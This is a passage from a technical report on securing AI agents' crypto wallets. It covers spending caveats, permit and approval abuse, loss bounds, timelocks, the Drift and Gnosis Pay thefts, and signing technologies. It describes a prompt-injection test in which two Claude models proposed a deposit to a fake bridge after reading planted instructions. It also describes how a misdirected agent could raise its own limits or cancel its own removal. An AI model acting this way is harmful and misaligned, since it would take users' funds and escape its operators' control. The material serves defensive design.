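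Wallets already support the drafts in part. MetaMask's *Advanced Permissions (ERC-7715)* describes, for example, an application that may spend 10 USDC each day for a month to buy ether. Applications and wallets still have to agree on what each permission means, because Ethereum's *ERC-7715* leaves the list of permission types open. The draft warns that if two types share a name, an application could request one and receive the other. An operator should therefore inspect the caveats in the signed delegation, not just the request.

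For an agent's payments, You et al. recommend combining three caveats: a maximum total, a time limit, and a fixed recipient with the function restricted to transfer. Fixing the recipient is not enough, because an agent that can still call a token's approve function could permit that recipient to withdraw tokens and send them to someone else.

### Permissions that outlast a payment

A token's approve function lets a named *spender* withdraw up to a stated amount later and send it to any address. If the amount is the largest number the contract accepts, most tokens treat the approval as unlimited. These withdrawals do not run the account's code, so a spender with unlimited approval can empty the company's account in one transaction, despite the hourly limit. The policy should refuse approvals, or allow only the exact amount for a known contract and require that none of the approval remains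 when the transaction ends.

An approval can also look like an ordinary payment. You et al. describe a buyer who tells an agent to pay a coffee merchant at most $25 by Friday. The agent asks the wallet to sign a *permit*, an approval in the form of a signed message. The permit names the merchant, 25 USDC and a Friday deadline, so every visible field matches the buyer's instructions. But the deadline only limits when someone can submit the permit to the token contract. After that, the permission lasts until someone uses or revokes it. A thief who steals the merchant's key a month later can use that permission to take the buyer's $25.

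To measure how often existing checks miss such problems, the researchers generated 2,130 transactions and signed messages and ran 62,979 test programs against them. The programs used 1,680 of the transactions and messages to break the buyer's limits. Of these, 265 had passed both a check of the visible fields and expiry date and a check against a list of permitted addresses. Simulating the intended payment let 840 through, partly because granting a permission doesn't change any balance.

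In one test, a permit for 285.09 USDC had a deadline 30.8 hours after signing. The test program submitted the permit immediately, then withdrew the money to an attacker's address 31.9 days after signing.

Their own checker, Closure, calculates everything that anyone could do with a signed message. It accepts the message only if the recipient, total amount and time of execution all stay within the buyer's instructions. It refuses any contract whose code is not on a list of known contracts. In the tests, it accepted none of the 1,680 harmful objects and rejected none of the 450 harmless ones.

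Payments have to be checked against the buyer's own instructions. With x402, a protocol for paying web services, the seller's server states the price and the address to pay, and a separate service checks the payment against that statement. Of the 780 harmful cases to which this check applied, it accepted 690 when the seller wrote the statement and 120 when the statement matched the buyer's instructions.

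A mistake with decimal places is also more dangerous in an approval than in a transfer. A transfer of a trillion times the right amount fails for lack of funds, but an approval of that size succeeds and lets the spender take the whole balance.

### Calculating the largest possible loss

A limit per period lets the operator calculate the largest possible loss in advance. Let *B* be the account's balance, *c* the most that can leave in a period of length *W*, and *T* the time from the first harmful payment until someone stops the agent. Assume nobody adds money during that time.

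With a *rolling window*, the engine adds up the payments of the last hour each time it receives a request, so no hour can contain more than *c*. If ⌈*T*/*W*⌉ means *T*/*W* rounded up, that many windows laid end to end cover the whole of *T*. Therefore

loss ≤ min(*B*, *c*·⌈*T*/*W*⌉)

With a *fixed window*, the total goes back to zero at set times, such as on the hour. An attack can begin just before a reset, so it can touch one more window:

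loss ≤ min(*B*, *c*·(⌈*T*/*W*⌉ + 1))

The weather-data company has *B* = $50,000, *c* = $5,000 and *W* = 1 hour. If its staff stop an attack within 45 minutes, it loses at most $5,000 with a rolling window and $10,000 with a fixed one. With a fixed window, a thief can take $5,000 at 9:59 and another $5,000 at 10:00.

| Time until someone stops the agent | Rolling window | Fixed window |
|---|---|---|
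| 45 minutes | $5,000 | $10,000 |
| 2 hours 54 minutes, as at Resolv | $15,000 | $20,000 |
| 10 hours, for example overnight | $50,000 | $50,000 |

An hourly limit alone therefore does little to reduce overnight losses. Adding a rolling daily limit of $10,000 would cap the overnight loss at $10,000. AESP combines rolling daily and weekly limits with a limit for each calendar month. The monthly limit resets at the start of each month, but the daily limit prevents an agent from spending two months' allowance around midnight on the last day.

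The bound fails if a small balance is refilled automatically, since a thief can take the new money as it arrives. It also fails if the engine checks two simultaneous requests before recording either. With $5,000 remaining, for example, two requests for $4,000 would both pass. AESP prevents this by checking and reserving the amount in one step. It keeps the reservation once a signed transaction has left the engine, because the agent could still broadcast it.

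*T* also continues after the operator presses a stop button. Wang notes that signed transactions and approvals survive a freeze, so *T* ends only when the operator has dealt with those too.

An agent that divides its work among sub-agents needs one shared budget. If five sub-agents each have their own limit of $5,000 an hour, together they can spend $25,000 an hour. *Bounded Agents* (2026) proves that the damage from a compromised sub-agent stays within its permissions and remaining budget if spending counts cumulatively down the delegation chain. AESP deducts each sub-agent's spending from its parent's budget, which also limits what the group can spend.

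### Losses that a transfer limit does not count

The bound covers only what the engine counts as spending. Suppose the company lets its agent trade on an approved exchange, and the hourly limit counts only payments to other parties. A misdirected agent swaps the entire balance from one token to another and back, 80 times in all, and loses 1% each time. What remains is

0.99⁸⁰ = 0.448, or 44.8%

The $50,000 account now holds about $22,400, although every trade stayed within the 1% price tolerance and the agent never paid anyone outside the list. An attacker who takes the other side of the trades can collect much of the difference.

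Counting the full value of each trade towards the $5,000 limit would reduce the loss to about $50 an hour, but the agent could then trade only a tenth of its balance each hour. A *loss budget* is less restrictive. The engine values the account before and after each trade and adds up the losses. With a budget of $1,000, it would allow the first two swaps, which lose $500 and $495, and refuse the third.

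Ghosh tested this defence with an exchange that took about 1.8% of each swap, which was within a limit of 3% per transaction. Without the guard, the attacker gained between $5,700 and $10,800. With a loss budget of $5,000 per session, the guard held the gain to $4,530–$4,760 in nine of ten runs and refused the first swap in the tenth. An attacker who can make the agent start a new session gets a new budget, so a daily budget seems safer.

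Ordinary fees and price movements also use up the loss budget. In a separate trial of 200 harmless transactions over five sessions, the guard refused nine because of the budget, in three of the sessions. It refused another four because a large trade could have exceeded the limit per transaction. An operator has to set the budget high enough for normal trading, and a patient attacker can take up to that amount.

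Making many small payments is a simpler way around a limit. If the company had only the $1,000 limit per payment, 50 payments would empty the account. *SoK* (2026), a survey of payments between agents, points out that a sequence of valid transactions can exceed the intended spending through repetition, splitting or timing. Turnkey's *Why the AI transformation in finance needs governance at the signing layer*, a vendor's description of its policy engine, lists value per transaction among the limits the engine enforces. A customer of any policy engine should check that it also limits total spending.

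Some contracts forward money to an address in the transaction's data. A bridge, for example, takes tokens on one blockchain and pays them out on another. If the policy approves the bridge but does not check the final address, the agent can pay anyone through the bridge. Ghosh gave two Claude models a wallet and planted instructions in the material they read. Both ignored a false invoice but proposed a deposit to a fake bridge. Ghosh's guard blocked the deposit because the wallet would have received nothing of value in return. It would have blocked a deposit to a genuine bridge for the same reason, so the operator needs a separate rule that names the bridge and the permitted final addresses.

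### Who can change the policy

An agent with administrator rights or an owner key can lift its own limits, so its login and session key should only let it request payments. Its access to the data that the policy engine uses is easier to overlook. If the recipient list comes from the company's supplier database and the agent can edit supplier records, it can add a recipient without changing the policy.

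AESP accepts a new policy only if it is signed with the owner's key, which stays on a phone or other device outside the agent's reach, so the agent can request a change but cannot make one. Raising the budget requires a fingerprint or face scan, while adding a recipient requires only an ordinary confirmation. For the weather-data company, adding a recipient deserves at least as much care, because a planted instruction could redirect every later payment away from the supplier.

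The approval request also has to reach the approver without passing through the agent. If the approver just types "yes" in a chat with the agent, a misdirected agent can describe a harmless change and request a harmful one. The engine should send the old rule and the new one directly to the approver's device, and the approver's signature should cover that exact change.

Tightening the rules should be easier than loosening them. One person on duty should be able to lower a limit or freeze the agent immediately. Raising a limit can require several approvals and a delay in which someone can object. Resolv's team lost time because pausing its contracts also required several people.

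MetaMask's *Design server wallets for AI agents with ERC-8004* (2025) shows how a key can undo this separation. The design puts the policy engine and the signer in an enclave and gives the agent an *agent key*, which proves who is making a request. A separate account key controls the funds, but the enclave encrypts it with the agent key, and a database outside the enclave stores the result. The agent key can also decrypt the output of the design's export function. An attacker with the agent key and a copy of the database could apparently recover the account key and sign without any policy check. An operator who adopts the design should disable exports and encrypt the account key with a key that the agent does not have.

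### Comparing the published designs

The designs differ considerably in how much evidence supports them:

| Design | What the authors prove | What they tested | What they assume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closure | An accepted message permits only transfers within the buyer's instructions | 2,130 generated objects and two local purchases; no wrong decisions in the generated set | The list of trusted contracts is correct, and ordinary transfers execute immediately |
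| Proof-Gated Signing | A transaction that executes stays within the value policy at every price in the assumed range | 260 scripted scenarios; the system stopped 131 of 140 harmful ones and allowed 117 of 120 harmless ones | Only the guard can use the key, prices stay in the range, and tokens report balances truthfully |
| AESP | No formal proof that the policy engine is secure | 208 software tests; results of the planned attack trials still to come | Every request passes through the engine, and the owner's device is secure |
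| MetaMask's server wallet | No proof | No published trial | The enclave is secure, and nobody steals the agent key |

Closure and Proof-Gated Signing have the strongest evidence, but in each case the same people designed the defence and most of the tests. Closure reduced this problem by also using a *fuzzer*, a program that tries its own sequences of actions. The fuzzer broke the limits with 49 of 56 harmful objects in a sample, but with none that Closure had accepted. An independent audit that Ghosh commissioned for Proof-Gated Signing found that an early version counted the amount the agent meant to pay, even when a token's fee reduced what the supplier received. Ghosh corrected this and added ten scenarios that exploit it. Neither study measured how often real agents make harmful requests, so the success rates do not predict losses in normal use.

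Proof-Gated Signing does not check permits and other messages signed outside a transaction, which are Closure's main focus. Closure does not check whether a trade was a good one. The guard in Proof-Gated Signing could supply the checks on trades, although neither paper tests the two systems together. Closure's proof also covers only one signed message at a time, or a pair of payments. Two payments of $25 could each satisfy an instruction to spend at most $25, so an operator who uses Closure also needs a running total, like the one in AESP.

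## Delaying large transfers so that they can be cancelled

The weather-data company can let its agent make ordinary payments without approval because a daily limit of $10,000 caps what a thief can take that way. For a larger payment, such as $12,000 for a year of data, the company can require people to approve it. But at Bybit three people approved a theft, and the money was gone less than three minutes later. A timelock would hold the approved payment for a set time, during which someone could review it again and cancel it.

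### Schedule, wait, then cancel or execute

OpenZeppelin, a company that publishes contract code for others to reuse, offers a contract called TimelockController. The contract holds the funds itself, so no key can pay them out directly. OpenZeppelin's *Governance* describes the route of an operation, which for the $12,000 payment would look like this:

1. *Schedule.* The agent, as *proposer*, submits the exact call it wants the contract to make, including the token's address, the supplier's address and the amount. It adds a *salt*, an arbitrary value that distinguishes otherwise identical calls. The contract hashes these fields into an identifier and starts a timer, which cannot be shorter than a minimum delay of, say, 24 hours.

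2. *Wait.* The details are public, so the company's staff can decode them and compare them with the invoice.

3. *Cancel.* A *canceller* can send the identifier, and the contract then removes the entry. The proposer may schedule the same payment again, but the timer starts from the beginning.

4. *Execute.* Once the timer has run out, an *executor* submits the fields again. The contract hashes them and looks for a matching entry, so the executor cannot change the recipient or the amount.

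According to OpenZeppelin's *Timelock Controller*, which documents the version for another network, Starknet, a change that shortens the minimum delay has to be scheduled and delayed like any other operation. A second operation with the same call and salt fails. If the company's software always used the invoice number as the salt, an agent that requested the same payment twice would succeed only once, provided it read the same amount both times. Scheduled payments don't expire, so the staff should cancel any that the company no longer wants.

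### Adding a delay to a Safe account

Gnosis Guild's Delay Modifier is a module that gives a Safe account a similar delay. People own the account, and the agent can only submit requests to the module, which puts them in a numbered queue. After a *cooldown*, anyone can execute the next request. The owners can also set an expiry time for requests.

According to the module's code on Gnosisscan, a website that shows contracts on the Gnosis Chain network, the owners cancel a request by moving the queue's counter past it. If requests 5, 6 and 7 are waiting and 6 is a theft, moving the counter to 7 cancels 5 as well, and the agent has to resubmit it. A request that fails during execution stays at the front and blocks the others until the owners skip it or it expires. The current cooldown applies even to requests that arrived under a longer one, so an owner who shortens it may release a theft already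 waiting.

The module delays only the requests that pass through it. The owners can still transfer funds with their usual signatures, or remove the module. *Self-locked assets for individuals*, a proposal on Safe's forum, would fix this weakness by adding a guard. The module is a reasonable restraint on an agent, but it would not have delayed the Bybit theft, because the owners themselves signed the transaction.

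*Timelock Guard* (Cuesta Cañada, 2026) describes a guard for that case, built at Optimism, which develops a network connected to Ethereum. The owners sign as usual, someone submits the signatures to the guard, and the account cannot execute the transaction until the delay has passed. The guard stores every waiting transaction in full, whereas OpenZeppelin's contract stores only the hash and announces the details once, in a notice that monitoring programs can miss. Cuesta Cañada thinks a timelock would probably have prevented the Bybit theft. That seems right if somebody had checked the queue with other software, since the altered website might have kept showing the transfer the signers expected.

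### Bitcoin's timelocks do not include a cancel button

Bitcoin has two kinds of timelock. An *absolute* timelock blocks spending until a stated date or block number. A *relative* timelock blocks spending for a set period after a block includes the output, so each new output can start its own waiting period. Relative timelocks are more useful for delayed withdrawals because an absolute timelock gives no protection once it expires.

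Neither kind lets anyone cancel. Suppose an output accepts only key A, and only after a certain date. If a thief copies key A, he and the owner both have to wait, and then whoever gets a transaction into a block first has the money. To cancel, the owner needs a second way to spend the same output, available sooner. If C is another key, this script provides it:

IF C CHECKSIG ELSE 144 CHECKSEQUENCEVERIFY DROP A CHECKSIG ENDIF

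Key A can spend only after 144 blocks (about a day), while key C can spend at any time. To pay someone, the operator first moves the amount into an output with this script and then waits. If the withdrawal is a theft, the holder of key C sends the money to a safe address before the 144 blocks have passed.

An ordinary Bitcoin script cannot control where a spender sends the money, so the main funds need a co-signer that signs only transfers into outputs of this type. Key C is also more dangerous if stolen than a canceller's key on Ethereum, which can only stop payments. A thief with key C can steal every withdrawal that is under way.

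### Who may cancel and who may pause

A *pauser* can stop all transfers from the account at once, without having to find the bad one. Together with the three roles in OpenZeppelin's contract, that makes four powers to hand out:

| Role | Who should hold it for an agent's account | What a thief could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer | The agent for payments, a quorum of people for changes to the account | Queue thefts, which still have to wait |
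| Executor | Anyone | Choose the moment after the delay when a payment happens |
| Canceller | People on duty who can act quickly | Block payments |
| Pauser | People on duty who can act quickly | Halt the account |

Anyone can be allowed to execute transfers, because the contract permits only transfers that have already been through the delay. Hyperlane's *Govern with timelocks*, a guide for operators of contracts that connect blockchains, recommends this so that payments don't depend on the proposer coming back online.

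The agent should not be the only canceller or pauser, because an attacker who controls it would not stop his own theft. It should also not be able to cancel other people's operations. OpenZeppelin warns in its documentation of a "proposer fight", in which a proposer cancels the operation that would remove it. Its contract makes every initial proposer a canceller by default, so if a company sets up the agent as a proposer and changes nothing else, the agent can cancel its own removal.

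Even if the agent's veto was taken away at setup, removing the agent as a proposer still takes 24 hours when the timelock is its own administrator, as OpenZeppelin recommends. An attacker can keep scheduling thefts during that time, and someone has to cancel each one. With the Delay Modifier, the owners can disable the agent's access immediately.

A human canceller's key can be stolen too. If the key can cancel any operation, the thief can block every delayed payment and perhaps his own removal, though he cannot take the money. Maple Finance's *Governor Timelock* describes a timelock whose cancellers cannot cancel role changes, so a thief could not block his removal. *ERC-8306*, a draft standard for timelocks, recommends requiring several signatures to cancel other people's operations, which protects against one stolen key but makes cancelling slower in an emergency.

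Optimism's guard is designed to avoid that choice. The first cancellation requires one owner's signature, the next requires two, and so on, up to three in a 3-of-5 account. When a transaction executes, the requirement returns to one. A thief with one owner's key could cancel every second transaction, but the owners could remove the stolen key on their second attempt, which might take two days with a 24-hour delay. If the agent were an owner, it would have the same power to cancel, which is another reason to let it only propose transactions.

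Trail of Bits places this division of roles on a scale of four levels. At level 1, one key controls everything. At level 2, a multisig controls everything, but an action still takes effect as soon as the last required signature is added. Level 3 adds timelocks and separate roles. Replacing a contract's code requires the largest quorum and the longest delay, changing everyday settings requires less of both, and pausing requires few signatures and no delay. Level 4 removes all administrative powers, so an attacker can't steal them, but nobody can correct a bug or intervene in an emergency either. Trail of Bits acknowledges that an exchange's cold wallet cannot work this way. An agent's account can't either if the company ever wants to add a supplier or replace a lost key, so level 3 is the realistic aim.

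### How long the delay has to be

A delay is useful only if

delay > time to notice + time to decide + time to get a cancellation into a block

Suppose the company receives an alert 5 minutes after the agent queues a payment, then takes 2 hours to reach staff who can judge the request and another hour to gather enough people to cancel it. The total is 3 hours and 5 minutes, plus usually a minute or so for a block to include the cancellation. A 24-hour delay leaves nearly 21 hours to spare.

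Suppose the same request arrives on a Saturday and the response takes 30 hours. A thief can execute it about six hours before the cancellation is ready. Because the thief chooses when to attack, the company has to plan for its slowest response, either by setting a 48-hour delay or by keeping someone on duty at weekends. Hyperlane recommends a delay of at least a day for contracts in production.

The first term is the most likely to be wrong. Five minutes is realistic for an automatic alert that a payment has entered the queue, but if planted text has misled the agent, the payment may look ordinary. The real supplier might not complain about a missing payment for weeks, so someone has to check every queued payment, for instance by phoning the supplier on a number the company already had. If the answer isn't clear in time, it makes sense to cancel, because having to repeat a genuine payment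 delays it by a day, while a mistaken approval costs $12,000. *ERC-8306* also suggests limiting how many operations can wait at once.

The delay on Gnosis Pay, a payment card linked to Safe accounts, failed this test by a wide margin. It used the Delay Modifier, and Coin Insider puts the wait at three minutes. The wait was intended to let card payments settle before the customer could move the money elsewhere. Youngman explains in the company's report, *Post-Mortem*, how attackers got into the queue on 1 June 2026. The module could check a signature by calling another contract, but it read the returned value without checking that the call had succeeded. The attackers wrote contracts that deliberately failed while returning the code for "valid", which let them queue withdrawals from other people's accounts.

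CertiK's *GnosisPay Incident Analysis* records one request entering the queue at 05:26 and a withdrawal at 05:57, although its text says the attacker waited for days, which these timestamps contradict. Gnosis Pay's monitoring flagged the first large transfer at 06:17 UTC, and the team found the cause at 08:06. If CertiK's times are also in UTC, the request was publicly visible for half an hour before any money moved, but the alert Youngman describes was for a transfer, not the queued request. The attackers took about $1.5 million, which Gnosis repaid.

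The Delay Modifier, a module meant to delay withdrawals, had a flaw dating from October 2023 that let outsiders start withdrawals. Safe's *Zodiac Module Vulnerability* (2026) lists version 1.1.0 as affected and the 1.0 versions as safe, and recommends removing an affected module.

### The Drift theft of 1 April 2026

Drift is a trading platform on Solana. A Security Council of five people controlled its settings through a multisig, and any two of them could make a change. The multisig software supported a timelock, but Drift had set it to zero.

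The thieves used a Solana feature called a *durable nonce*. A Solana transaction normally contains a reference to a recent block and expires about a minute after signing, so a transaction signed by mistake is harmless unless someone submits it quickly. A durable nonce replaces that reference with a value stored in a special account, and the signed transaction remains valid until the value changes. People use it to sign on offline devices, which can take longer than a minute. But only the account's designated controller can change the value, so a signer who regrets an approval may be unable to withdraw it.

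The attackers began preparing long before anyone signed. According to a Drift statement quoted in Devitt's *Six Months in the Making* (2026), people posing as a trading firm approached Drift's contributors at a conference in autumn 2025. They built trust over several months and distributed malicious software, according to CoinGape's *Drift Hack Update*. In June, Drift (2026) reported that the security firm Mandiant had attributed the attack to a North Korean group it calls UNC6862.

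BlockSec's *Drift Protocol Incident* (2026) reconstructs the final weeks from the ledger and Drift's own timeline:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 March | The attacker withdraws 10 ether from a service that hides the origin of funds and uses it to create a worthless token, CVT. He then trades CVT with himself to give it a price history near $1. |
| 23 March | Four durable nonce accounts appear. Two are linked to council members and two belong to the attacker. |
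| 27 March | Drift replaces a council member and moves to a new multisig, which makes the approvals collected so far useless. |
| By 30 March | Another durable nonce account appears, linked to a member of the new council. The attacker has two approvals again. |
| 1 April, 16:05 UTC | About a minute after Drift makes a routine test withdrawal, the attacker submits two transactions signed in advance. |

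Four Pillars, a research firm, dates the last nonce account to 31 March, the day before the theft, but BlockSec's earlier date fits Drift's timeline better.

The first transaction on 1 April proposed a new administrator for the platform and recorded one approval. The second, about two seconds later, added the other approval and executed the change. Four Pillars found that the attacker, as administrator, then used a single transaction to allow CVT as collateral for loans, assign it a price source that he controlled, and raise the withdrawal limits so high that they had no effect. He then deposited CVT, borrowed real assets against it and made 31 withdrawals in about 12 minutes.

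Drift first estimated the loss at about $280 million, according to Bloomberg's *A $280 Million Crypto Hack Exposes a Human Weak Link in DeFi* (2026). BlockSec counted $285.3 million, and Drift later put the loss at $295 million in its *Recovery plan for affected users*.

It remains unclear how the attacker got the approvals. *Drift Loses $285 Million*, by wublock, relays Drift's first explanation, that social engineering or disguised transactions probably deceived the signers. BlockSec likewise says that nobody compromised the signers' keys. But Drift later reported malicious software, so the attacker may have controlled some devices.

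A 24-hour timelock would have prevented the second transaction from both approving and executing the change. The new administrator would have had no powers until 16:05 on 2 April, and the council would have had a day to notice the proposal to hand the platform to an unknown address. Drift had completed its planned changes on 27 March, so this one should have stood out. A day would also have been enough time for the team to react, since Four Pillars says the team issued a public warning about two hours after the takeover.

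However, it was probably the missing money that alerted the team, and a proposal waiting in a queue moves no money. The suspicious nonce accounts had been visible on the ledger for nine days without anyone raising an alarm. The attacker evidently followed the council's activities closely and might also have scheduled his change during the move to the new multisig, when an unfamiliar administrative transaction would have attracted less attention. A delay also begins only when an approved proposal reaches the blockchain, so it gives no warning of approvals that someone has collected and is keeping for later.

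Beanstalk, a stablecoin project robbed in April 2022, had a timelock, which Drift lacked. Trail of Bits says nobody was monitoring the one-day delay and calls the theft preventable. It gives no further detail, but the theft was preventable only if someone who noticed the proposal had the power to stop it.

Four Pillars recommends delaying changes such as a new administrator by at least 48 hours. It adds that Drift's program let the administrator remove several protections at once. If the program itself had delayed any increase in the withdrawal limits, the old limits would have stayed in force during the theft, even with the attacker as administrator. Drift has announced a new community-governed multisig and two independent audits before it reopens.

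### What a delay costs

Trading agents lose most from a delay, so a loss budget controls their large trades better than a timelock does. If an agent schedules a purchase for tomorrow and the price rises by more than its tolerance before then, the trade fails. Anyone can also read the order during the delay, buy first, and sell to the agent at a higher price. This publicity matters less when an agent pays a supplier's invoice, because the ledger would show the payment anyway.

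Delays can also cause losses on loans. Suppose an agent has borrowed $14,000 against ether worth $20,000, and the lending platform sells the collateral once the loan exceeds 80% of the collateral's value. The platform will sell if the ether's value drops below $17,500, a fall of 12.5% that can happen in a few hours. If the agent notices the fall and schedules a deposit of more collateral, the deposit will arrive a day later, which may be after the sale.

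The delay also slows repairs. A fix to the account's code is public while it waits to take effect, and an attacker who compares it with the old code may find the bug in that time. The operator therefore needs a way to pause the account before publishing the fix. Trail of Bits expects pausing to become less effective as attackers send more transactions privately, because defenders learn of those transactions only when they execute.

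A delay also gives the blockchain's state more time to change between simulation and execution, so the account has to check conditions such as a minimum amount again when the transaction executes.

### What to delay and what never to delay

As with policy changes, actions that only reduce risk should take effect immediately, while those that give someone more power or move a lot of money should take effect only after a delay.

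| Action | Delay | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Payment to a listed supplier within the hourly and daily limits | None | The limits already cap the loss |
| Larger payment, or any payment to a new address | 24 hours or more | Someone can check it against the company's own records |
| Adding a recipient, raising a limit, replacing an owner, adding a module or changing the code | At least as long as for large payments | One such change can cancel the effect of all the other rules |
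| Shortening the delay or removing a canceller | The full existing delay | An attacker would otherwise do this first |
| Adding collateral to the company's own loan, up to a fixed amount | None | The money stays in the company's position |
| Pausing, cancelling, lowering a limit or withdrawing a permission | Never | Every minute helps the attacker |
| Resuming after a pause | A larger quorum, and a delay if the business can bear it | A thief would try to undo the pause |

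Some designs don't protect the delay itself. In the sample code of *ERC-8306*, the administrator of a role can immediately set the role's delay to zero, so someone who steals the administrator's key would need only one extra transaction to get around the timelock. An operator who uses that code should apply the same delay to the function that changes it.

The exemption for collateral must be as precise as a rule for a bridge. Many lending contracts let the payer credit a deposit to someone else's account, so the policy must exempt only deposits credited to the company's own account.

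In an emergency, the company may want to move the whole balance before an attacker does, and a 24-hour wait would be too long. It can allow one undelayed transfer of any size to a recovery address that people chose when they set up the account and whose keys the agent cannot reach. Changes to that address must still wait the full 24 hours. A thief who triggers the transfer then interrupts operations but sends the money to the company's own reserve.

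## Comparing the options and assembling a design

Signing speed matters for an agent's everyday payments because they go out at once, and a trading agent can lose money while it waits for a signature. If a payment has to wait 24 hours, it makes no difference whether signing takes a tenth of a second or five seconds. MetaMask rejected threshold signing for agents' wallets in October 2025 partly because of the delay, saying that signing takes 4 to 5 seconds when five nodes hold the key, though most published benchmarks are faster.

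### How long a threshold signature takes

*Crossroads* (2026), a paper on holding assets from several blockchains under one threshold key, gives signing times for groups of 3 to 15 signers. *Threshold Signatures for Central Bank Digital Currencies* (2025) describes tests of Dfns' CGGMP21 software in a payment system. Silence Laboratories' *Presign calculator* compares CGGMP21 with a DKLs protocol, as run on rented cloud servers in September 2026. NEAR One measured computing time on a laptop, then added a calculated network delay.

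| Source | Protocol and signers | Machines and network | Time for one signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMask | DKLs (2019), five signers | Not stated | 4–5 s |
| *Crossroads* | Threshold ECDSA, 5-of-5 | One machine, simulated round trip of 50 ms | 0.75 s |
| *Crossroads* | The same | Simulated round trip of 250 ms | 3.56 s |
| *Threshold Signatures for Central Bank Digital Currencies* | CGGMP21, 2-of-3 | Local test | About 1 s |
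| Silence Laboratories | CGGMP21, 2-of-3 | Three 16-processor servers in one zone | 2.0–2.7 s of presigning, then 26 ms |
| Silence Laboratories | DKLs (2023), 2-of-3 | The same | 64 ms of presigning, then 7.5 ms |
| NEAR One | FROST, 16 signers | Laptop, with 100 ms added per round | 0.2 s |

Distance between signers explains much of the spread in signing times. Five signers in the *Crossroads* tests needed about 14 round trips per signature, so signing time rose almost in proportion to network delay. They would match MetaMask's figure only if each round trip took roughly 300 ms, as it might between distant continents. The protocols differ, so MetaMask's nodes may have been closer together and its software slower. MetaMask expects fewer nodes and better servers to reduce its signing time. *Thetacrypt* (2025) tested several kinds of threshold cryptography on up to 127 servers and found that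 in large groups, the number of participants and the network delay mattered more than the choice of scheme.

An agent's wallet rarely needs five active signers. With presignatures, the agent and one co-signer need only one round of messages after the agent decides to pay. NEAR One puts this at about 100 ms on a network with a 100 ms delay, compared with about 1.6 seconds for 16 signers using its older ECDSA protocol with nothing precomputed. *Threshold ECDSA in Two Rounds* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2025) cuts the signing protocol to two rounds. A language model often takes longer to decide on a payment than any of these protocols takes to sign it.

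The number of signatures per second can be a tighter limit than the delay. On the 16-processor servers, Silence Laboratories produced 316 presignatures a second with DKLs and 5.4 with CGGMP21. The company builds DKLs software and keeps its full data private. One of its results also looks odd, because the full run on 32-processor servers averaged 706 presignatures a second, while short tests never exceeded 341. Even a roughly twofold error would leave DKLs far ahead in this test.

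Threshold signing performed worse in the tests for central bank currencies, which measured a whole payment system. Under heavy load, it cut transfers within one provider from 190 a second to about 10.7, and transfers between two providers from 60 a second to about 1.2. Everything ran on one laptop, and some signatures had no presignature ready, so a properly equipped system should slow down less.

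### The four options side by side

HSM suppliers publish signing rates more often than delays. Microsoft's Azure cloud service measured 330 signatures a second with one of its HSM product's three partitions, on secp256k1, the curve used for Ethereum's ECDSA signatures. All three partitions together may reach three times that rate, but Azure advises customers who need a guaranteed rate to plan for the rate of one partition. AWS lists 3,000 signatures a second for two of its newer dedicated HSMs, but on a different curve, P-256. *Post-Quantum Cryptography Migration in Australian Real-Time Payment Infrastructure* (2026) assumes a delay of 0.5 ms for a card in the same server and 2 ms for an HSM on the network, without measuring either.

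Enclave suppliers offer little independent evidence for the delays they quote. Turnkey's *Security infrastructure for wallets* claims 50–100 ms and Privy claims 100 ms. *PASS* (2026), a design for dividing one wallet into subaccounts, handled 18,291 withdrawal requests a second in an AWS Nitro enclave. This suggests that simple bookkeeping inside an enclave need not slow an agent down, though the figure is not a signing rate.

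The policy check can easily take longer than the signing. Sambrook and Sovio used a language model on the same machine to review signing requests, and throughput never exceeded about 0.8 requests a second. As simultaneous requests rose to 20, the average wait grew from 0.6 to 23.6 seconds.

A multisig's delay depends on who signs. Automated signers can respond in milliseconds, while people have to notice the request first. Threshold Network's *How fast do the five Safes move today?* found that some transactions took minutes and others took a full day, nearly all of it spent waiting for signatures. Transactions slowed down when the most active signer was asleep.

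The extra network fee for a multisig is now small. Safe's *Gas estimation* gives 21,000 gas for any transaction and about 7,000 more per signature, so three signatures add another 21,000 gas. *Crossroads* priced that much gas at $0.009 on Ethereum on 10 June 2026. At the highest gas price in Ghosh's estimates, it would cost about $1.60.

Prices are harder to compare because suppliers may charge by the hour, by the request or by private contract. The table therefore lists what the operator has to pay for instead of prices.

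| | HSM | Enclave | Threshold signing | Multisig |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signing time | 0.5–2 ms assumed, plus the trip to the device | 50–100 ms claimed | 7.5 ms with a presignature in one zone; up to 5 s without | Milliseconds for machines, minutes to a day for people |
| Signatures per second | 330 on Ethereum's curve (one Azure partition); 3,000 on P-256 (two AWS devices) | Turnkey claims millions "in minutes" | 5.4 (CGGMP21) or 316 (DKLs), 2-of-3 on 16-processor servers | Usually limited by people |
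| Network fee | One signature | One signature | One signature | About 7,000 gas per signature on Ethereum |
| What the operator pays for | At least two devices, or a cloud service | A server or a supplier's service | Several servers, and perhaps a licence | Signing devices and people's time |
| Chains and curves | Whatever the device supports | Whatever the program supports | One protocol for ECDSA, another for Schnorr | A separate account on each blockchain |
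| Evidence of who approved | The device's log | The program's log | The signers' logs | The public ledger |
| Dependence on a supplier | The maker's firmware or the cloud provider | The processor's maker or the cloud provider | The developers of the protocol software | The contract's developers; the website is replaceable |
| One part down | A second device takes over, if there is one | A new copy starts, if it can obtain the key | 2-of-3 needs the spare share online; *n*-of-*n* stops | 3-of-5 continues with up to two signers missing |

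"HSM" covers several products, so an operator should check the specific product. AWS's shared key service supports secp256k1. Azure's capacity figures include secp256k1 but not Ed25519, which Solana needs. For availability, AWS recommends at least two dedicated HSMs in different zones, and three if newly created keys must survive a failure.

A fault at the supplier can also affect every customer. HashiCorp's *Increased Authentication Latency with AWS CloudHSM hsm2m.medium Instance Type* reports that logins to AWS's newer HSM slowed when many clients connected at once. AWS fixed the firmware in December 2025. An operator with two of these devices would have had the same problem on both.

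Ordinary HSMs are also awkward to combine with threshold signing. *Threshold Authorization Without Threshold Signatures* (2026) points out that ordinary HSM firmware does not compute a signer's part of a threshold signature. An HSM can instead sign only after verifying approvals from a quorum. This works on any blockchain whose signatures the device supports, but a single device then holds the whole key.

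### A design for $10 million

BlockSec recommends choosing a different combination for each portion of the money, depending on how quickly it has to move. Suppose the weather-data company has grown and now holds $10 million. It could divide the money like this:

- The *treasury* holds $9.7 million in a 3-of-5 multisig. A guard delays every transaction by 48 hours, including changes to the account itself, and any owner can cancel one.

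- The *reserve* is a contract with $250,000 that can pay only the agent's account. It sends up to $50,000 at a time, after a six-hour wait and at most once a day. Staff on duty can pause it, and only the treasury can change its rules.

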